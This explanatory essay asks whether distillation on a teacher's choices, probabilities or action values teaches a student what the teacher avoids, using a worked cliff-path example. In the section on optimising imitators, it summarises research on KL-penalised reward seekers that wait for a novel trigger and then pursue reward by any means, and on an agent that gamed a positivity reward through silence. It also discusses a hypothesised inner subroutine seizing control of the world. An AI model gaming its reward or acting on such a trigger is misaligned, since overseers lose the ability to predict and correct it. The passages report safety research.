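# Whether training on a teacher's full preference scores transmits what the teacher avoids

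## What a teacher can hand over, and what it means to learn an avoidance

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. Engineers use it mostly to get a small model that performs nearly as well as a larger, more expensive one. Researchers who work on robots and game-playing programs do something very similar, which they call imitation learning, and they usually call the teacher the expert. In both cases, the student learns from what the teacher does or from the scores that determine what it does.

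Part of a teacher's skill is avoidance, a disposition not to take an action because it rates that action badly. For example, a driving program may avoid pulling out in front of lorries, so the record of its driving contains no example of this. A student trained on this record may still learn the avoidance, or it may learn only what to do in the recorded situations. Training on the teacher's scores for every action, including those it never takes, may transmit the avoidance, depending on what the scores contain and how much of that the student learns.

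### States, actions and transfer data

A state is the situation in which a model must act, and an action is one of the things it can do there. A policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. For language models, *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the state, and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action. A language model therefore commonly has more than 100,000 possible actions at every step.

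The transfer data are the states on which the student receives the teacher's signal. They may come from the teacher's behaviour, an existing dataset, or the student. In on-policy distillation, the student acts or writes and the teacher scores what it did. The choice of states is separate from the choice of signal, so a teacher can give very detailed scores in states where nothing dangerous is possible.

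### The cliff path

A walker on a cliff path has four possible actions. Walking on is worth 10, walking slowly 9, and turning back 2. Stepping off the edge is worth −20 in one version of the example (a broken leg) and −100 in the other (a fatal fall). Each number is an action value, the expected sum of rewards if the agent takes that action in its current state and follows its policy from then on. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) write the value of action a in state x as Q(x, a). The value vector lists the values of all the actions in a state.

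The teacher on this path does not always take the best action. It chooses by softmax, a formula that turns any list of scores into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z(a)/T) / Σ exp(z(b)/T)

z(a) is the score of action a, exp is the exponential function, the sum Σ runs over every action b, and T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, while a lower one concentrates them on the highest-scoring actions. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which most work on soft labels builds on, uses the formula in this form. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) uses it to make teachers from action values, with a temperature of zero denoting a teacher that always takes the highest-valued action.

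Dividing the walker's scores by a temperature of 2 gives 5, 4.5, 1 and −10 (or −50). Their exponentials are about 148.4, 90.0, 2.7 and 0.000045, which add up to 241.1. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the probabilities.

| Action | Value | Probability if the drop is −20 | Probability if the drop is −100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk on | 10 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| Walk slowly | 9 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
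| Turn back | 2 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Step off | −20 or −100 | about 2 in 10 million | about 8 in 10²⁵ |

The two numbers in the last row differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁷, but both are zero when rounded to six decimal places or estimated by watching the walker for a year. The other three rows don't help distinguish the two cases either, because they change by only about one part in five million when the broken leg becomes a fatal fall.

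### Five signals, from poorest to richest

A teacher can hand over as little as its top choice. On the cliff path, that is "walk on", whichever drop lies beside it. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) tests this as one of three ways to train students from teacher programs that play Atari games. The student's loss falls as it gives more probability to the teacher's highest-valued action, and the teacher's other scores are not used.

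A sampled choice is one action drawn at random according to the teacher's probabilities. Top choices and sampled choices are both hard labels, meaning the target is a single action. One sample carries little information, but a thousand from the same state would include roughly 615 "walk on", 373 "walk slowly" and 11 "turn back", which is a fair estimate of the teacher's probabilities. The estimate fails for stepping off the edge, because it takes about five million draws, on average, to see one step off the −20 drop and more than 10²⁴ to see one off the −100 drop. A student that trains on text written by a teacher also sees only one sampled choice per token, and *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) describes training on such text as the usual route in recent distillation of large language models. One reason is that many companies that sell a closed model do not expose its token scores, as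 *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) points out.

With soft labels, the student receives the teacher's probability for every action, so a single visit to the cliff gives it the whole column of the table. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) lists what this adds to a hard label: which alternatives are plausible, how confident the teacher is, and whether a token is just a weaker choice or something the teacher would never write. How much of this information the soft label keeps depends on the temperature. Rusu and colleagues chose 0.01 for their Atari teachers, whose action values were often very close together. At that temperature, the cliff teacher would give "walk slowly" a probability of about 4 in 10⁴⁴, making its soft label almost identical to a hard label.

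Logits are the raw scores that go into the softmax. They add less to the probabilities than one might think. Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, so the scores 10, 9, 2, −20 and the scores 110, 109, 102, 80 produce identical behaviour. And anyone who knows the exact probabilities and the temperature can work backwards to the gaps between logits, because the gap between two actions equals T × ln(p(a)/p(b)), where ln is the natural logarithm. For the −20 drop that gives 2 × 15 = 30, which is the distance from 10 down to −20. For the −100 drop it gives 110. So on paper the soft label already contains the entire difference between a broken leg and a death. What the logits change is the form of the target: the student has to match −20 or −100 and not one of two numbers that are nearly zero. (The terminology is loose. "Logits distillation" of a language model usually means matching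 the probabilities computed from the logits, as it does in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026), and is then a soft-label method.)

The cliff teacher's logits and action values are the same numbers, but only because the example was set up that way. Most networks that output probabilities were trained to make the right action likely, and that training doesn't tie a very low logit to a very bad outcome. A language model may give a token a tiny probability because it would begin a dangerous instruction, or because it is a misspelling. A vector of action values removes this ambiguity because it is measured in units of reward and has a meaningful zero, but few teachers can provide one. Viano and colleagues treat access to an expert's action values as a separate kind of feedback, which some imitation algorithms assume. In their own setting, the student can ask the expert only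 what it would do, and has to infer a useful value function from the answers.

Soft labels, logits and action values can all score every available action, but in practice the student often receives only some of the scores. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, report that language model distillation almost always keeps only the teacher's k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. In the studies they cite, k is between 10 and 128, with vocabularies of 128,000 to 262,000 tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a variant that samples 256 tokens at each position according to the teacher's probabilities and sets the target for all the rest to zero. In the cliff example, top-k distillation with k = 3 gives the student the same probabilities, 0.615, 0.373 and 0.011, for either drop, so the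 difference in the exact probabilities is lost before training starts.

Developers truncate a teacher's distribution to save computing resources, but some now avoid doing so. The *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report describes training one model on the complete distributions of more than ten teachers. The developers store each teacher's last internal state and recompute the logits from it when needed. The student trains on its own outputs with reverse KL, which is related to the loss described next.

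### Cross-entropy and forward KL

A training loss is a number for how far the student is from its target, and training adjusts the student so as to make the number smaller. Write p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. The cross-entropy is

CE = −Σ p(a) ln q(a)

With a hard label, p is 1 for the target action and 0 for the others, so the sum shrinks to −ln q(target). With a soft label, every action counts in proportion to the teacher's probability for it. Cross-entropy does not fall to zero even for a perfect student, because the teacher spreads its own probability over several actions. The remainder is the teacher's entropy, −Σ p(a) ln p(a), and subtracting it leaves the forward KL divergence (KL is for Kullback and Leibler):

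KL = Σ p(a) [ln p(a) − ln q(a)]

This sum is zero exactly when the student and teacher agree on every action. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) uses the same sum, taken over the whole vocabulary, as the loss for each token.

Suppose a half-trained student gives the four actions on the cliff probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05. The cross-entropy is 0.802 and the teacher's entropy is 0.717, so the forward KL is only 0.085, even though the student steps off the edge one time in twenty.

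The teacher's entropy does not depend on the student, so on a fixed set of states, minimising either loss gives the same result. With unlimited data, so does training on sampled hard labels, because, as Wang and colleagues note, the average loss on those labels equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy. They add that with finite data and a student of limited size, hard and soft labels can still produce different students.

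A low forward KL is evidence only that the student agrees with the teacher. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports an example from on-policy distillation on science questions. Early in training, the forward KL became small while the cross-entropy and the teacher's entropy both climbed towards 12 nats, which is equivalent to choosing uniformly among about 163,000 tokens. The KL was small because teacher and student were both close to guessing at random on the text the student was producing.

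### Three things a student might learn

Suppose a trained student does not step off the cliff. It may have learned only not to choose that action. It may also have learned to rank the action below the other three. Or it may have learned how bad the action is, so that it internally distinguishes −20 from −100.

A student can easily have the first without the other two. Suppose a student always takes its highest-scoring action and gives the four actions scores of 10, 4, 1 and 3. On an open path it always walks on, so watching it there will never reveal a fault. If a rockfall then blocks the way ahead and leaves only turning back, which it scores 1, and stepping off, which it scores 3, it steps off. A student with the right ranking would turn back.

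A ranking of actions is not enough for weighing risks. Suppose a short cut across loose stones is worth 14 if the walker's footing holds, but there is a one in ten chance of going over the edge. If the drop is worth −20, the short cut is worth 0.9 × 14 − 0.1 × 20 = 10.6, slightly better than walking on. If the drop is worth −100, the short cut is worth only 2.6, and the walker should not take it. The drop ranks last among the original four actions in both cases, so a student that knows only the ranking cannot tell when the short cut is a mistake.

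A game-playing program can avoid a move without having learned to avoid it. In complicated games, many moves are illegal at any given moment, and developers often "mask" them by adding a large negative number to their logits, which makes their probability nearly zero. As *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, a masked move then contributes no gradient (the signal used to adjust scores during training), so its logit doesn't change. The program never makes the move, but only because of the mask. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020), Huang and Ontañón also tested what happens when the mask is removed after training.

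In language models, too, choosing and ranking do not always improve together. A common measure of ranking, defined in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), is the share of answer pairs in which the model scores the better answer higher, with ties counting half. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) applied a measure of this kind to models trained on pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers, and found that the models failed to reach high accuracy even on their own training pairs. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a rival's. Later the two moved in opposite directions. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) found that models trained on ranked pairs were generally much better at telling good answers from worse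 ones than models trained only to imitate good answers.

### Four views

There are four views on what a student needs to learn an avoidance. The first is that the teacher's choices are enough, because a student that copies a careful teacher won't take the actions the teacher avoids. The second favors soft labels, the teacher's full probabilities, because the relative probabilities of the actions it rarely takes show how it distinguishes among them. The third favors action values, because bad and catastrophic actions both get probabilities near zero, while their values remain distinct. The fourth is that none of these signals should be relied on for rare dangers, and that the avoidance should be taught directly, with examples of what not to do or with pairs of better and worse actions.

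## The case for training on the teacher's choices alone

On this view, a student doesn't need the teacher's preference scores. If a careful teacher never takes an action, a student that faithfully copies the teacher's choices won't take it either, even if the student doesn't know how bad the action would be.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. If a program trained to imitate people did both, it would be an extremely poor imitation and easy to tell from a person. Most of the objections they answer involve a goal-seeking subroutine that forms inside the imitator and takes over its behaviour. In one, the subroutine directs the imitator's attention so that it predicts people accurately, and infers that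 it could predict even better by first taking control of the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subroutine would have no reason to infer that its choices affect anything outside the computation, because they never had before.

The argument assumes that an advanced student imitates its teacher well, and its strength depends heavily on how well. It is easy to tell a program that seizes power from a human, but a program that departs from its teacher once in ten million decisions would pass almost any comparison. If the departure is a fatal action, that could still be too often.

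### How a choice counts against the alternatives

A student can learn to drop an action that nobody ever mentions to it, and the reason lies in the gradient of the cross-entropy. Let z(a) now stand for the student's logits and q(a) for the probabilities that softmax makes of them at a temperature of 1. Then ln q(a) = z(a) − ln Σ exp(z(b)), and since the target probabilities p(a) add up to 1, the cross-entropy becomes

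CE = −Σ p(a) z(a) + ln Σ exp(z(b))

Take the derivative with respect to the logit of one action, c. The first term gives −p(c). The second gives exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(b)), which is q(c). So

∂CE/∂z(c) = q(c) − p(c)

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the student's probability minus the target probability. Training therefore lowers an action's logit when the student gives it more probability than the target does, and raises it when the student gives it less. Forward KL has the same gradient because it differs from cross-entropy only by the teacher's entropy, which doesn't depend on the student.

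The half-trained student gives the four actions on the cliff probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05. If it is trained on one hard label, "walk on", the gradients on the logits are −0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05, so the other three logits fall, including the one for stepping off the edge. The four gradients add up to zero, as *Distillation with Errors* (2026) proves they must for any differentiable loss computed from softmax probabilities. Each recorded choice is therefore also evidence against the other actions the teacher could have taken.

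The push against an unseen action equals the student's current probability of taking it. The push is 0.05 when the student steps off one time in twenty and 0.0001 when it steps off one time in ten thousand. It weakens as the student steps off less often, but it reverses only if the teacher steps off.

### Sampled choices and top choices

When the teacher samples its actions, a single hard label is a noisy version of the soft label. The target for action c is 1 with probability p(c) and 0 otherwise, so the average gradient is q(c) − p(c), the same as with the soft label. For "walk on", the gradient is −0.50 in the 61.5% of cases where the walker walks on and +0.50 in the rest, which averages to −0.115.

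| Action | Student's probability | Gradient from the soft label, or from sampled labels on average | Gradient from the top choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk on | 0.50 | −0.115 | −0.50 |
| Walk slowly | 0.40 | 0.027 | 0.40 |
| Turn back | 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.05 |
| Step off | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.05 |

Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, checked this on language models. They trained students of 300 million parameters from a teacher of 3 billion, and at each position they stored only a few tokens sampled from the teacher's distribution. With about 12 distinct tokens, the gradient pointed within 4 degrees of the one from the full distribution and had the same size. When they kept the teacher's 12 most probable tokens, the angle was 58 degrees, and with the top 300 it was still 30. The top tokens give a biased target, which pushes every token outside the list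 towards zero however plausible the teacher finds it. Sampling has no such bias, and about five distinct sampled tokens per position were enough to bring the student's loss level with full distillation. (Ordinary training on a teacher's text, with its one sample per position, is noisier than any of these.)

Top-choice labels don't average out to the teacher's probabilities, because the target is "walk on" every time. The loss is therefore lowest for a student that always walks on. In the table, training pushes down hardest on walking slowly, a good action, only because the student currently gives it a probability of 0.40. It treats turning back and stepping off identically. The student ends up favoring walking on more strongly than the teacher does and learns nothing about how the other actions compare.

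For avoidance alone, though, this is hardly a defect. The push against stepping off is 0.05, to six decimal places, under all three kinds of label. A record of top choices also leaves out the teacher's rare slips, which a long enough record of sampled choices will contain.

### What absence proves

Suppose the record contains n choices and the dangerous action isn't among them. If the teacher takes that action with probability r each time, independently, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest r that the record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 0.05:

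n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. A thousand choices without a fall show that the teacher falls less than about 0.3% of the time, and ten thousand lower the limit to 0.03%.

That is a weak guarantee when a mistake would be catastrophic. A student that matched the 0.03% limit would step off the cliff 300 times in a million visits to it. The −20 walker actually steps off about twice in ten million choices, and it would take about 16 million recorded choices without a fall to show that its rate is that low.

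The rule also holds only if the record comes from situations like those the student will face. Ten thousand steps on a wide path are poor evidence about steps on a narrow one. But a student doesn't learn each state from scratch. If it already treats cliff edges alike, or was trained on text saying that people die when they fall, it may need far fewer examples than 3/n suggests. The rule limits what can be concluded from the record alone, and anything further depends on how the student generalises.

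### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a student that learns only from choices but accounts for this uncertainty. It starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator (their word for the teacher), each with a prior weight. Each demonstrated choice raises the weight of the candidates that gave it a high probability.

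At every step, the student shortlists each candidate whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the candidates ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer picks. The student then takes each action with the lowest probability that any shortlisted candidate assigns to it. When the shortlisted candidates disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the student lets the demonstrator choose the action and learns from that choice.

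For example, one shortlisted model of the cliff walker might give the four actions probabilities of 0.62, 0.37, 0.01 and 0, while another gives them 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. The student takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, which are 0.50, 0.30, 0.01 and 0. These add up to 0.81, so it asks for help the other 19% of the time. It never steps off the cliff on its own, because one shortlisted model giving that step a probability of 0 is enough to exclude it.

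The main assumption is that the true demonstrator is on the list, which may be infinite but must be countable. Some results also require fairness, meaning that the world and the demonstrator react to an action the same way no matter who picked it. Otherwise the setting is very general. Earlier theory assumed the student could start again after a mistake, but Cohen and colleagues do not.

They prove that the true demonstrator stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also prove that the cubes of the query probabilities have a finite expected sum, at most |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of actions. The student therefore asks less and less often, though it may never stop.

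The design guarantees a limit on the probability of any single action. While the true demonstrator is on the shortlist, the student's own probability of taking an action can't exceed the demonstrator's. Including the cases in which the demonstrator decides, the total is at most twice the demonstrator's probability. So on the cliff, if the walker steps off twice in ten million choices, the student and the walker together do so at most four times in ten million.

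The guarantee about whole histories is far weaker. It limits the student's probability of any event that would be unlikely under the demonstrator over t steps. This limit goes to zero as the demonstrator's probability does, but only logarithmically. With generous figures of four actions, a thousand steps, a prior weight of one half on the truth and α = 0.01, the limit is below 1, and so informative, only if the demonstrator's probability for the event is under roughly 10⁻²⁷⁰⁰⁰. For events that the demonstrator would never cause, the limit is zero. The theorem is therefore useful for absolute prohibitions but almost useless for an ordinary softmax teacher, which gives every action some probability.

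In practice the student may do much better than the worst case. Cohen and colleagues simulated a student learning from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. The student started with about half a million candidate models of the agent's habits. Some clients insist on a Michelin star every time and leave the first time they don't get one. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the student asked for help about 487 times per run, roughly 4% of the occasions when a client wanted a restaurant, and no client ever left. So it learned some absolute avoidances from choices alone. But its candidates included the correct model of the agent, an assumption Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many real settings. They also have no general advice on setting α. A language model trained in the usual way keeps no shortlist of candidate models and has no built-in way to hand a decision back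 to the teacher.

### When someone optimises the imitator

Developers usually train an imitator further with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results, and add a penalty for drifting from the original. The penalty is usually a KL divergence weighted by the new model's probabilities. They hope that if the new model stays close to an imitator of careful people, it will also stay close to careful people.

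Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a model can stay close to a good imitator and still do things the teacher never does. Suppose the teacher never steps off a cliff and the imitator does so one time in a thousand. The forward KL from teacher to imitator is only 0.001, so the imitation looks excellent. A new model that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the teacher is infinite because it sometimes steps off the cliff.

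Their main theorem concerns situations that have never come up before. It treats the imitator as an ideal Bayesian predictor, which considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter explanations more weight. For any model of the walker, there is a second model that behaves identically until the first snowfall and then maximises reward by any means, even walking over the edge. If it has never snowed, both models fit the record equally well. The second gets less weight only because it is longer, and the difference is small if "snow" and "maximise reward" are short to describe. The imitator must therefore assign some probability to the switch, so a reward-seeking model can wait for snow and then pursue reward by any means with only a modest KL penalty.

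More training data barely helps. The upper bound on the KL divergence doesn't depend on how long the imitator watched the teacher. A longer record only means that the simplest event that hasn't yet happened is slightly harder to describe, and the complexity of that event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as both the imitator and a pupil talking to a schoolteacher. The trained agent wrote the schoolteacher's lines and earned reward when the pupil's replies sounded positive. Its total KL budget was 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the pupil counts as neutral and earns half marks, and once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent added almost no KL. A language model that compared transcripts rated the untrained imitator's teaching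 better 89% of the time. A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the imitator would produce in about one in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that real teachers keep answering pupils with silence even that often.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an unrealistic algorithm and that the experiment confirms only part of the argument. Silence was both simple and well rewarded, but the high reward wasn't what made it simple, as the theory would predict. The result also has little bearing on plain imitation, since this kind of silence seldom appears when one just samples from the imitator. But it undermines the idea that an avoidance learned from choices will survive later training. As a remedy, they propose measuring the KL from the imitator that asks for help, whose probabilities (with high probability) never exceed the teacher's. Nobody has yet found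 a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

### Bridges and gardens

The best recent evidence in favour of hard labels comes from ordinary language model distillation. Wang and colleagues trained students on a weighted sum of the soft-label loss and the loss on one token sampled from the teacher. The mixture beat soft labels alone on all seven of their main pairs of models. These are the average benchmark scores, with forward KL as the soft loss:

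| Teacher and student | Hard labels only | Soft labels only | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 3B | 52.5 | 51.9 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 1.5B | 42.8 | 46.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 0.5B | 24.8 | 31.2 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 1B | 16.4 | 23.3 | 26.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4B to 1B | 11.2 | 14.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B to 1.5B | 52.4 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B to 1.3B | 44.7 | 46.8 | 47.9 |

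Hard labels alone beat soft labels alone in only one row, so the results support adding the teacher's choices to its probabilities, not dropping the probabilities. Surprisingly, adding hard labels made the students match the teacher worse on text the teacher had written. The students still did better because they stayed closer to the teacher on text they wrote themselves, where early errors can lead to later ones.

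Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing a text into bridges and gardens. At a bridge the next token has to be exact, like a plus sign in a derivation. In a garden several tokens will do, such as "excellent" or "great". They tell the two apart with a measure of risk, κ(a|s). Force the token a once in state s, let the teacher write the rest, and add up the mismatch between student and teacher along the way. Call the expected total Q(s, a). Then

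κ(a|s) = Q(s, a) − Σ p(b|s) Q(s, b)

A token's κ value is the extra mismatch that follows from choosing that token instead of letting the teacher choose. A state is a bridge if the sum of κ over all tokens exceeds a threshold. On this account, hard labels help at bridges because they concentrate the student's probability on one token, while soft labels help in gardens because they preserve variety.

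Sampled labels and soft labels have the same average gradient, so with unlimited data they would produce the same student. To show that hard labels concentrate the student's probabilities, the proof assumes that, late in training, the hard-label student puts nearly all its probability on whichever token was sampled, and that the soft-label student is underconfident at bridges. The first assumption can hold when a student is trained repeatedly on a fixed set of texts, with one sampled token at each position. It can't hold when the same spot on the cliff is labelled "walk on" one time and "walk slowly" the next. So the benefit comes from limited data, which makes sampled labels act rather like top choices. A control experiment is consistent with this. Entropy regularisation, which adjusts the spread of the student's probabilities in the same way at every token, raised the soft-label score of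 the 3B Qwen student from 51.9 to 54.5 without any hard labels, most of the way to the mixture's 55.2.

The word "risk" can also mislead, because κ measures imitation error, not harm. A token that begins a dangerous instruction can have a low κ if the student then copies the teacher's next words accurately. In the extreme case of the cliff, stepping off is the walker's safest choice by this measure. Its κ is zero or below because a fatal fall leaves no later choices to get wrong.

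The experiments come closest to testing avoidance in a set of artificial dialogues with "forbidden-constraint" states. At these states, a scripted teacher gave its preferred token 94% to 98% of the probability and shared the rest among three alternatives, so none of the alternatives was something the teacher almost never does. In the printed example, the token in question is the word "budget" in "do not mention budget". The measure depends on whether the student writes the prohibition correctly, not on whether it then avoids the subject.

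## The case for the teacher's full probabilities

Soft labels give a student information about actions the teacher rarely takes. On the cliff, a student that matched the labels exactly would learn from one visit that the walker prefers turning back to stepping off. If the student saw only sampled choices, it would need about 90 visits, on average, to see the walker turn back once.

### Dark knowledge

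For a network that classifies images, the image is the state and each possible answer is an action. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier will rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, and is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. The soft label preserves this difference, which is lost in the hard label "BMW". Researchers call this information about wrong answers dark knowledge. It can vary between images of the same class. For example, a classifier may give one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give another 2 those two probabilities reversed.

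Numbers this small barely affect the cross-entropy, so Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature for both teacher and student during training. An answer with a millionth of the top answer's probability at a temperature of 1 has half the top answer's probability at a temperature of 20, and an answer with a billionth has about 35%. In the cliff example, stepping off would have a probability of 0.078 at a temperature of 20 if the drop is worth −20, and 0.0016 if it is worth −100, a difference a student could plausibly learn.

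Dark knowledge is mostly knowledge of which things resemble each other. The carrot has a low probability because the picture doesn't look like a carrot, regardless of how much harm the mistake would do.

### A digit the student never saw

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Their teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units, trained on images shifted by up to two pixels in any direction, and made 67 test errors. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20. The student never saw a shifted image, so it seems to have learned from the soft labels some of what the teacher had learned from shifted images.

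They then removed every 3 from the transfer data. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 3s in the test set, so it recognised 87% of the 3s without ever having seen one. It could learn this from the soft labels because some 2s look a little like 3s, and the teacher gave "3" a higher probability on those. It could not have learned this from hard labels, because with no image labelled 3, every training step would have pushed the probability of "3" down.

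Most of the student's errors occurred because its bias for 3 was much too low. A bias is a constant that the network adds to an answer's logit whatever the image. Because of the gradient of the cross-entropy, training stops moving a bias only when the student's average probability for that answer over the transfer data equals the teacher's. The transfer data contained no 3s, so the teacher's average probability for "3" was very small. The student therefore learned roughly what a 3 looks like, but also that 3s practically never occur.

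Raising the bias for "3" by 3.5 multiplies the odds of "3" against any other answer by about 33. This change cut the student's errors to 109, with only 14 on 3s. The student then recognised 98.6% of the 3s, but its errors on the other digits rose from 73 to 95.

In a more extreme test, the transfer data contained only 7s and 8s, and the student got 47.3% of the test images wrong. When Hinton and colleagues lowered the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6, the error rate fell to 13.2%, so the student recognised at least four in five images of the eight digits it had never seen.

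These results give some hope that a student can learn to avoid a danger missing from its transfer data. Suppose a walker's transfer data include paths of many widths but no cliff edge. If the teacher gives turning back a slightly higher probability as the path narrows, the student may learn from the soft labels when to turn back, and do so at an edge. But the digit tests also suggest that the student's biases would make it too likely to walk on at an edge. Turning back was almost never right on the training paths, so its bias would be too low, as the bias for 3 was. Walking on was nearly always right, so its bias would be too high, as the biases for 7 and 8 were.

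A developer could correct the biases only by knowing how far off they were. Hinton and colleagues chose 3.5 and 7.6 because those values gave the best results on the test set, which contained the missing digits and their correct answers. A developer with no labelled examples of a danger can't tune the biases this way, and one who had such examples could train on them directly. Digits are also an easy case, since there are only ten answers and the missing ones share strokes with the others. The soft labels may contain no information about a danger that resembles nothing in the transfer data.

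### How many examples each signal needs

Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, calculate how fast a student can learn from three kinds of teacher. With |S| states, |A| actions and n examples, the student's worst-case error shrinks like √(|S||A|/n) if each example is a state and one sampled action. If the teacher also gives its probability for the sampled action, as an early version of OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 did, the error shrinks like |S||A|/n. If the teacher gives its probabilities for every action in that state (the full soft label), the error shrinks like |S|/n, regardless of the number of actions.

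With 1,000 states and 100 actions, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the rates work out as follows.

| What the student receives in each state | Error after 10 million examples | Examples needed for an error of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sampled action | 0.1 | 1 billion |
| A sampled action and its probability | 0.01 | 10 million |
| The full soft label | 0.0001 | 100,000 |

The gap arises because a student with hard labels has to estimate each probability by counting, and its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. A student with soft labels receives the teacher's exact probabilities the first time it visits a state, so its only errors are in states it has never visited.

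For the middle kind of signal, the obvious loss weights each sampled action's cross-entropy by the teacher's probability for it. However much data the student has, this loss leads it to probabilities proportional to the squares of the teacher's. On the cliff, the probability of turning back would fall from 0.011 to about 0.0002. Zhao and Zhu show that matching the logarithms of the probabilities with a squared error avoids this problem.

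Hard labels do much better than the worst case when the teacher nearly always takes the same action in a given state. Their error can then shrink like 1/n too. A careful teacher may well behave this way in a dangerous state, so soft labels may have the smallest advantage where avoidance matters most.

The error in these results is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, averaged over states according to how often they occur. It doesn't depend on how harmful a mistake is. If a student at a cliff gives stepping off 0.001 more probability than the teacher does, and walking on 0.001 less, its error there is 0.001. The error is the same if the extra 0.001 goes to walking slowly instead. If cliffs make up one state in a thousand, either mistake adds only a millionth to the average.

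Even with the error of 0.0001 in the last row of the table, a student could copy the teacher perfectly almost everywhere and still step off every time in the states that make up 0.01% of visits. With full soft labels, the remaining error is of this kind, because it all comes from unvisited states, where the theory doesn't constrain what the student does. A real network would carry over something from similar states, as the digit student did, but Zhao and Zhu's model doesn't include similarity between states.

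### Less noise in each label

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, attribute the benefit of soft labels to reduced noise. On the cliff, the half-trained student gives the four actions probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05. With soft labels, its cross-entropy is 0.802 on every visit. With sampled hard labels, it is 0.693 when the walker walks on, 0.916 when the walker goes slowly and 2.996 when the walker turns back. The average is still 0.802, but the value varies between visits with a standard deviation of about 0.26.

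Menon and colleagues prove that when the soft labels are the true probabilities, the soft-label loss never has higher variance than the hard-label loss. The variances are equal only if, in each state, every label that can occur gives the same loss, as when only one label can occur. Lower variance makes the average loss on a small dataset a better estimate of the student's true average loss. In their experiment on artificial data with known probabilities, soft labels clearly improved a simple student when the training set was small, and the advantage shrank as the set grew.

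When the aim is to copy a teacher, the teacher's probabilities are the true ones by definition, so the proof applies directly. Soft labels remove a lot of noise about uncommon actions but almost none about an action the teacher practically never takes. In the cliff example, more than four fifths of the variance comes from turning back, and only about one part in 70,000 comes from stepping off.

The case is weaker when the developer wants the student to be right, not just to match an imperfect teacher. Menon and colleagues then count the gap between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones as a second source of error. They trained image classifiers with 8 to 56 layers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and used each as the teacher of an 8-layer student. The deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities became less reliable, and the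 14-layer teacher produced the best student.

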